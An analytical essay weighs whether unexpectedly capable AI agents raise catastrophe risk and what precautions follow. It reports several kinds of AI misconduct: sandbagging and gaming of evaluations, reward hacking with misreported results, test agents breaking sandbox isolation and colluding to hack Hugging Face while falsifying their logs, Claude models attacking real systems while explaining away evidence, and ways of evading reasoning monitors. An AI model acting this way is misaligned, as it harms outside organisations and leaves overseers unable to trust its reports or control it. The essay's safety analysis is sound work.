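Forecasters who expect automated AI research sooner than they used to still have to decide whether that makes a catastrophe more likely. In 2023, several people who worried about that risk argued that better agents could make AI safer, and some of their reasons still apply.

### The case that success is bad news

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

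1. Agents that beat forecasts leave people less time to prepare for dangerous ones.
2. Developers and governments designed their precautions for weaker agents.
3. Tests have understated what agents can do, so agents may have further abilities that nobody has found.
4. Developers get agents to finish long tasks through training that rewards good results however the agent reached them, and this can also reward cheating and concealment.

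If all four premises are true, surprising success should raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form, but people have argued for each premise separately.

AISI raised the problems of time and precautions in a letter to the British prime minister, which it published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned that using AI to develop AI could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, and that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep stronger systems under control. AISI also worries about partial automation, because if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect later models. AISI says it doesn't know when or how much progress will speed up, and that shortages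 of chips or training data could slow it down.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who encouraged the project that became METR, expected developers who underestimate their systems to invest too little in precautions. For example, a company that underestimates what a thief could do with its model may guard it too weakly. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes that its models can't tell a test from real use. Despite these risks, Christiano guessed that better agents were good for safety overall.

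OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give some support to the worry about tests, because they found examples of sandbagging, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI also says that fixed tests cover only known risks and that stronger models notice signs of an artificial setting, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. But models don't always behave better in tests. OpenAI found that the models most inclined to reason about their evaluators obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

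Nadav Brandes argues that a capable model is less safe if its abilities come from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text. He made this case in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, posted on LessWrong at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had announced its reasoning models o1 and o3. A model that only learns to predict text imitates human writers. Its training puts little pressure on it to exceed human ability and doesn't reward planning ahead or strategic lying, because it is scored on the next word. Reinforcement learning on hard problems scores the final result, so it rewards planning, and superhuman ability where that helps. It also does nothing to keep a model's written reasoning honest, since reasoning that carries hidden information can earn the same score. Brandes objects only to reinforcement learning meant to make models more capable. He accepts lighter reinforcement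 learning that makes a model more helpful, and he considers scaffolds relatively safe if the model inside them learned mostly by predicting text.

Cotra made a related argument in 2022, in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*. She argued that a takeover by misaligned AI was more likely than not under three simplifying assumptions: companies race to train the most powerful models they can, training with human feedback keeps working on ever larger models and harder tasks, and companies make only a naive effort at safety. An unexpectedly long time horizon is evidence for her assumption about training, but it is little evidence of whether companies will race or be naive about safety.

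A surprise supports some of the four premises much better than others. It leaves less time, though the loss can be small. For example, the time horizon seems to have passed Cotra's median forecast only about three months early. A surprise makes precautions inadequate only if people are slow to adjust them. If a new model scores higher than forecast, the forecast was wrong, but the test may have worked well. We can't tell from an agent's success alone whether training rewarded cheating. That depends on how developers improved the agent, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

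### Learning of an ability and creating it

People who ask whether it is bad that agents are better than expected may want to know what to believe after learning this, or what would happen if somebody made agents better sooner. A blood test that finds a disease is bad news, but the test doesn't make the patient ill, and it may lead to treatment. Similarly, METR's November results could reasonably make someone more worried, but the agents could do a week's work whether or not METR measured it.

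Christiano wrote mainly about measuring agents and publishing the results. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding of AI's abilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times as large as the harm from any resulting speed-up. He argued that the people pushing hardest for progress already had a good idea of what the models could do, so publishing would mostly inform officials and others outside the field.

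So someone can consistently welcome a measurement that makes them more worried and still oppose a project to build better agents. In practice the two are linked, because a published result can attract investors. Christiano considered this a downside of publishing, but thought it was smaller than people feared.

### Christiano's reason for hoping that agents would improve

Christiano's case for better agents rested on the kind of agent people were building in 2023. An agent like AutoGPT prompted a language model for one step at a time, and the model proposed steps that people would approve of. He thought even the models available then would avoid sub-plans people would find unacceptable. The goal was written as a sentence, so the agent had no score to exploit. He wrote that agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

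A good scaffold would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this made deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims, and he linked that danger to the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit. With a weaker model, more of the work would happen between calls to the model, in steps people could read, check and interrupt.

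Christiano's other reason was overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump in ability. He called this "dry tinder". If developers made the easy improvements early, fewer would remain when models were more dangerous.

He put rough numbers on this. Suppose better agents speed up AI progress by one day now. That day is lost to preparation. But because some easy improvements are already gone, progress is slower later, and he guessed that this returns half a day. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. The net effect, measured in present days, is

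−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

In general, if r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day, the net effect is −1 + rv. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9 and thought v might often be much more than 2. The result changes a great deal within those limits:

| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
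| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

He argued for a high v largely on political grounds. He thought governments respond mostly to what AI can already do, so he considered one extra day for policy work in 2023 worth far more than two days a few years earlier. He expected the value to double several more times.

The sum of zero leaves out the safety advantages of readable agents, and counting them, he leaned slightly towards thinking better agents were good. But he strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents to improve safety, partly because companies would look for the same improvements anyway. As an analogy for the overhang, he imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because spending would have been much harder to scale up and further progress would have been easier to regulate.

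The same formula gives a less favorable result with 2026 values. Christiano pointed out that r must average zero over all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day just brings the future a day closer. It can be well above zero only in neglected areas, where a lot of later investment would otherwise find easy gains. Agents were neglected in 2023, but they are now among companies' main products. If r has fallen to 0.1, a later day has to be worth ten present days for the speed-up to break even. The extra value of later days has probably shrunk too, because some of the powerful systems Christiano wanted to save time for already exist.

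As Christiano noted, r can also be negative. That may now be true of agents that speed up AI research, since a day gained this year also speeds up next year's progress. If we lose another half-day later as a result, and that time is worth double, the total is −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2.

### From a 10% risk to a fraction of 1%

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a much stronger claim in 2023, that "language agents", whose goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in a file, are much easier to align than agents that learn from a reward. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when it already had more than enough. They argued that a language agent would avoid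 both mistakes because it gets its instructions in English. Its model has already learned that flipping a brick isn't stacking it, and that keys are useful only for opening chests.

They applied this to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had split the risk from misaligned AI into steps. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that somebody has built artificial general intelligence.

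| Step | Carlsmith | With a large reduction | With a modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

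The lower estimate holds only if it is near-certain that developers will build this kind of agent. If there were a 10% chance that they built another kind, for which Carlsmith's figures held, that alone would contribute a risk of about 1%, which is 20 times Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's total. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw that companies would have an incentive to invest in agents trained by reinforcement learning if those performed better. They suggested using reinforcement learning only in modules for narrow skills, and said they weren't recommending that anyone improve agents in general.

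They also thought it would be hard for a model inside a language agent to pursue its own goals, because nobody would tell it that its outputs control an agent. That is no longer a safe assumption, because today's scaffolds give the model a list of the tools it can use.

A planning overhang, in which models' planning gets far ahead of their ability to act, would be a different reason to want agents early. For a while, language models could write good plans but were poor at pursuing goals. If planning improved for years while agents stayed poor, the first competent agent would have excellent plans from the start. If competent agents came sooner, their plans would still be weak, and people could watch them fail. On this view, it would be safer to speed up agents and slow down planning tools. Some safety research could also backfire, because a method that raised a model's planning to human level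 would help people little, since they can already plan, but would greatly help a future agent that otherwise couldn't.

This argument was easier to act on when planners and agents were separate systems. The same model now often does both jobs, so improving one usually improves the other. AutoGPT let people watch agents fail early, as the argument recommends, but that was three years ago and can't be repeated with today's models.

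### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers probably wouldn't build agents the way Christiano described, because splitting a task into readable pieces hardly improved performance and AutoGPT didn't really work. He thought the fastest way to get capable agents was to train models end to end in complicated environments, much like games, and reward them for reaching the goal. Their planning would increasingly happen inside the model, and their written reasoning would become a less faithful record of it. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard to audit or align. He still agreed that publishing information about capabilities was good overall.

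Christiano answered that models did well mostly by imitating human steps of thought. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He also offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing.

A similar disagreement came up under Brandes's post. One commenter compared two equally capable systems, one built on a very powerful model that answers at once and the other on a weaker model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing. The commenter considered the second safer because people can read more of what it does. Brandes replied that equal ability was the wrong basis for comparison, because the priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability, and reinforcement learning makes it easier to pass that level.

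The commenter's comparison helps a company choose how to build an agent of a fixed capability. But when agents turn out more capable than expected, Brandes's comparison is usually better, because capability hasn't stayed fixed. A more readable design may reduce the added risk without eliminating it.

### What has happened since

Habryka was right about how developers would build agents. If METR is right about what sped up the growth of time horizons, reinforcement learning made much more than a marginal difference. Seth Herd, replying to Brandes, was somewhat reassured that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions rather than to accomplish things in the world. Brandes worried that real-world training would soon become common. Developers have since moved a good part of the way toward such training by training models on whole runs in which the models use tools.

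Christiano's hope about reward hacking also failed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on very hard tasks in long autonomous runs. The models often cheated without making it clear, skipped difficult parts, and wrote up incomplete work as finished. Their write-ups sometimes convinced an AI reviewer, even when its instructions named the kind of cheating to look for. Redwood Research blames this mainly on reinforcement learning with poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. METR's count of hacked successes on long tasks shows that the problem isn't limited to one user. In an AISI hacking test that a faulty setup had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system.

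Christiano's defenders could fairly say that he was discussing agents made of prompted steps and that developers built something else, but they would be conceding Habryka's main point.

But reward hacking doesn't have to keep growing with ability. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often the security company Gray Swan found it in 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of the strongest public models had some of the lowest rates, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour if they work on it. However, low rates on known tests don't show that models have stopped doing it in week-long jobs. Redwood Research gave a 70% chance that the problems it described would shrink greatly within a year, but expected similar ones to persist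 on tasks where even experts disagree about the right answer, which include much of safety research.

Written reasoning has a more mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why it became so useful for safety from 2024. A language model processes text through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. This written record is called a chain of thought. Developers introduced it to make models more capable, but it also let people read much of the reasoning behind an action. For about two years, the most capable agents did much of their difficult thinking in readable text, which is closer to Christiano's expectation than to Habryka's.

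After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Greenblatt helped investigate. He wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

Even when agents' messages are readable, there can be too many for people to read. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages. At one minute per message, reading them all would take a person 45,000 hours, or more than 20 working years. In practice, other AI systems have to do most of the reading.

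Models' written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. In March 2026, researchers led by OpenAI tested whether 13 models could change their written reasoning on request, for example by leaving out certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that they succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. For later tests with reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Financial Express reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

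OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. They therefore don't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages within ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But in some tests, Astra wrote much less after merely learning that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

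Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than before. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed problems of at most about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That is 2.7 doublings, whereas METR's time horizon grew by at most 1.3 between Claude Mythos Preview and the working week that Faisal reports for models such as Astra. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Christiano's gap between snap judgements and written reasoning seems to have narrowed this year after growing for a long time.

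The length of an agent's reasoning still offers some protection. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving a particular thought out of their reasoning when told to, but have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. An agent working on a secret plan for a week would probably have to write far more than that.

Even this protection might not last if models stop reasoning in words. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model can feed its internal numbers back through its layers instead of first turning them into text. Nobody can yet read those numbers reliably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the original report confused but gave no details, according to Infobae. He also says OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

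AISI's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might get harder. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. So Habryka's forecast about readable reasoning was early, but it looks more accurate each month.

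### How far one surprise should move an estimate

One result may not justify a large change in someone's estimate of the risk, even if they accept the whole pessimistic argument. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose there are two possibilities. In the fast world, AI automates its own research within a couple of years, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. In the slow world, this takes much longer, and the risk is 3%. A forecaster gives the fast world a 30% chance, so their overall estimate of the risk is

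0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 3% = 5.1%

Now agents reach a time horizon of more than 40 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster had thought this 35% likely in the fast world and 15% likely in the slow one, or 21% likely overall, about the same as Cotra's 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of being in the fast world is now

(0.3 × 0.35) / (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 50%

The new risk estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3% = 6.5%. The surprise has raised it by about a quarter.

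If agents hadn't reached 40 hours, the same forecaster should have lowered the estimate to about 4.7%. The two possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely they are, average to the original 5.1%. Anyone who becomes more worried whenever agents beat a forecast should become a little less worried when agents don't. If every possible result makes them more worried, they have made a mistake.

Measurement error makes the update smaller. If METR's result is so noisy that it would appear 30% of the time in the fast world and 18% of the time in the slow one, the risk rises only to 5.9%. A second surprise also deserves less weight if it comes from the same tasks or the same company. It should barely change the estimate if it mostly repeats the first, whereas treating it as fully independent would raise the risk to 7.9%.

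The effect depends even more on how different the two worlds are. Someone who puts the risk at 60% in the fast world and 50% in the slow one is already so pessimistic that speed makes little difference, so the original surprise raises their total risk estimate only from 53% to 55%. Two people can therefore agree about what the surprise implies for forecasts but disagree about how bad the news is.

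So far the example has covered only time. Suppose the gain came from a better scaffold around a weaker, more readable model, and this cuts the risk in both worlds by a fifth. The estimate is then 5.2%, almost the same as at the start. If the gain instead came from reasoning that people can't read, and this raises the risk in both worlds by a fifth, the estimate is 7.8%. In this example, the way the agents improved affects the estimate about as much as the improvement itself.

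People can also respond to bad news by reducing the risk. If developers learn that the risk is 6.5% and take precautions that remove a quarter of it, 4.9% remains, which is slightly below the forecaster's original estimate of 5.1%. If nobody had measured the agents, people might have gone on believing the risk was 5.1% when it was 6.5%.

### Which surprises are bad news

On most of these views, it is bad news if agents become more capable by doing more of their reasoning out of sight. Christiano's case depended on steps that people could read, so it gives no reason to welcome such a gain. Redwood Research has proposed two ways to detect this kind of gain. One applies METR's time-horizon method to maths problems that a model has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The other estimates how many steps in a row a model's design allows before the model has to produce something readable.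 If an agent's horizon grows while both measures stay flat, the improvement is probably in reasoning that people can still inspect. AISI's result for maths without written working suggests that this isn't true of GPT-6 Astra.

Unexpected acceleration of AI research is also bad news on most views, because it leaves less time for safety work and may shorten that time further later. The main exception would be if AI sped up safety research at least as much. Redwood Research doubts that this would happen by default, because AI work that only looks finished does more damage in areas where work is hard to check, such as safety research.

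Discovering that a widely used model has had a dangerous ability all along is also bad news, because its precautions were inadequate throughout. The absence of a disaster is only mildly reassuring if hardly anyone knew how to use the ability. Finding the ability is still better than missing it, and developers may be able to add protections before attackers learn to use it.

People can reasonably disagree about whether it is good or bad news for safety when a better scaffold makes an unchanged model more capable. Brandes considers such systems relatively safe if the model learned mostly by predicting text, and Christiano would add that the improvement uses up overhang, which leaves less room for a sudden jump later. But few leading agents now contain a model trained mostly that way, and a scaffold that lets an agent run for a week also gives it more opportunities to do harm.

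People also disagree about whether a longer time horizon on verifiable tasks, with readable reasoning and no increase in reward hacking, is good or bad news. It leaves less time to prepare, but it lets researchers see sooner how agents behave on long tasks. Good behaviour on short tasks is weak evidence of this, because an agent can't secretly depart from the plan it announced until it is able to carry out plans at all. The value of seeing this early depends on whether anyone would slow down after seeing something alarming.

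The hardest case to classify is an unexpected improvement in judgement, such as agents designing evaluations that METR would use. These agents could do safety research that today's agents do badly. But AI companies would also lose one of their main remaining reasons to have people choose experiments, so the effect on risk would depend on whether safety or capabilities research gained more.

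## Setting precautions that hold if agents beat the forecast

People who disagree about whether unexpectedly capable agents would be good news can still agree that safeguards should be ready before they arrive. OpenAI's safeguards weren't ready in July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

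### 1,200 agents that should have been alone

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

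Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because in an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks, nobody can get the text by using the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right text for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper that describes the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't built such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had.

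The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain falsified entries, all apparently small trials. METR found that the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

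METR's findings have important limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week of activity. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attacking agents. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI had more than a month's warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen both this and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents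 got onto the internet by another route. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The company assumed that agents in separate environments would stay separate, and that strange behaviour in a test was mostly a nuisance for the people running it. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at first that the messages between agents mattered. With a better forecast of hacking ability, they might have taken the June alarm more seriously, but they still wouldn't have known that hundreds of agents would work together.

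### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

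By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each by a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. In every case, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It withdrew that judgement after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems then installed, had repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that they were real, the model acknowledged possible harm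 more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The incidents combined ability, faulty setups and recklessness in different proportions:

| Incident | Surprising ability | Fault in the setup | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Found unknown software flaws and organised hundreds of agents | Impossible tasks and a shared service that agents could misuse | Knew the attack was outside the task |
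| Claude Mythos 5 | Little; it used basic techniques | Open internet | Explained away strong evidence that its targets were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Little | Open internet; a real company shared the fictional target's name | Recognised the company as real and assumed it was a permitted target |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Little | Open internet | Misread the evidence, then stopped when it realised its target was real |
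| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet assessed in depth | Open internet | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The internal model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after the reruns, because it continued the attack in most of them.

Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right, but the recklessness could still do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

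In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so less often, but still in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates may be too high, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as the Mythos 5 incident, and one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and results, without the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. So a developer that relies on reading its agents' reasoning also needs at least one monitor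 that isn't shown that reasoning.

### How early a threshold has to trigger

If a threshold triggers only when agents become dangerous, it triggers too late, because testing a model and building protections takes time. Suppose this takes six months. Time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in six months if they double every seven months, and 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. If the protections have to be ready before agents reach a horizon of D hours, the work has to start when they reach

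D × 2^(−L/T − e)

Here L is the time the work takes, T is the doubling time, and e is an allowance for measurement error, counted in doublings.

If protections take six months to build and must be ready when agents reach a 160-hour horizon, about a month of human work, the work has to start when agents reach 88 hours, assuming horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, it has to start at 50 hours. These figures leave no allowance for error. Measured horizons can easily be off by three-quarters of a doubling, and allowing for that lowers the 50 hours to 30. The best public agents are already past that point, at about 40 hours.

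A company that plans for the median forecast will have its safeguards ready too late half the time, which isn't cautious. The median forecast for November 2027 is a time horizon of 280 hours, with an 80% range of 120 to 660 hours. A company that accepts a one-in-ten chance of being unprepared therefore has to prepare for agents with a 660-hour horizon, though it may never need all of that preparation.

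Hours of work are also an incomplete measure of danger. METR thinks the agents on OpenAI's message board did things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even if it ran for a very long time. A threshold based on testing one agent at a time would not have accounted for this. Developers that run thousands of agents at once need to test what large groups of them can do, including groups the developer didn't intend to create.

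### Testing by the calendar or by the gain

A company could run its full set of safety tests every six months. Outsiders can easily check whether it has done so, and the company doesn't have to decide whether a new model is a big enough advance to require testing. But a fixed schedule gives less protection if progress speeds up beyond the forecast, because agents can then improve 3.2-fold between tests instead of 1.8-fold.

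Testing after every fixed gain avoids this. If the company runs the tests whenever horizons have grown by half, it tests about every four months at the slower doubling time and every two months at the faster one. But someone has to measure the gain to know when a test is due. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI ability, although he still prefers the idea of pacing it to that of a pause. That objection is strongest for month-long tasks, where METR's measurements are weakest.

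A workable compromise is to run a small set of tests on every new version of a model, and the full set as soon as the small set shows a large gain or six months have passed. The small set would catch most sudden jumps, and running the full set at least every six months would catch gains that the small set can't detect.

The tests also have to cover models the public can't use. Most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI didn't intend to release, and one of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal model. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered either model. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, its horizon is about 1.8 times as long at the current rate. Someone who can measure only public models should therefore lower the 30-hour starting point to about 17 hours, which is roughly where Claude Mythos Preview was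 in the spring.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is meant for a surprise in which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, which could make all later forecasts too slow. METR had already judged that Anthropic's July models plausibly crossed that threshold.

METR's November assessment makes that more likely but not certain. AI's estimated contribution is about 1.7x, less than a doubling, but applying METR's 80% share for AI to both ends of its range gives 1.2x to 2.4x. The threshold only requires a doubling to be plausible, so Anthropic should treat it as crossed.

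That wording has the same purpose as the margin in hours. If estimates of the pace can be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the pace could already have doubled when the estimate is 1.3x, and a company that waits for an estimate of 2x may not act until the pace has tripled. But "plausibly" also leaves the decision to judgement, which at present is mostly Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators such as METR get access only at the companies' discretion. Anthropic has offered six METR staff "employee-like" access, but they would still be far less independent than a bank examiner.

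### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in response to an ability the model already had. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model as capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's sceptical blog post, relays Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead.

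Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before Epoch AI's trend line would have reached its scores. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with software that blocks hacking requests. Defenders had therefore had only about two of those seven months to prepare. Organisations with early access could use that time well, but the rest had to rely on Anthropic's safeguards and on rivals being slow to catch up.

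Restricting customers also does nothing about agents that misbehave inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in started in a test environment where OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see everything the model could do. Testers will keep doing this, because they would underestimate the model's ability if they left the safeguards on. So they have to guard the test environment as if the model were more capable than they expect.

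### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei used to argue mainly for building AI carefully. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress since the summer had helped convince him that developers also had to slow down. On 30 November, he set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do voluntarily.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

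Amodei would make that wait a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend it and that safety research would be exempt. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Regulators could block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

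A fixed waiting period slows a company down most when its models are improving each other fastest. A 60-day wait affects a third of each cycle if the company finishes a new model every six months, but the whole cycle if it finishes one every two months. No one has to forecast the pace correctly for this to work, although someone still has to decide which models are enough of an advance to trigger the wait.

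### Two or three days

The most damaging objection to the training delay is that it hardly delays anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his team's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so the later run can start with better methods. The waiting periods do more, but only if companies keep them up while AI takes over AI research:

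| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the real delay is shorter because the previous model keeps helping with research during each wait. If every new model makes research 30% faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by only 14 × (1 − 1/1.3), or about three days. Six waits delay it by about 19 days, which is consistent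 with Lifland's estimates.

One reply is that the delay should be judged by whether better security and alignment methods are in place when training starts, rather than by its length. Six weeks may be enough for some of that work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. This is a fair defence against thieves and careless mistakes, but a weaker one against loss of control, because nobody knows how to make much more capable agents reliably safe. Lifland expects that learning how to do so will take many years.

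He would rather pause AI research and development now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

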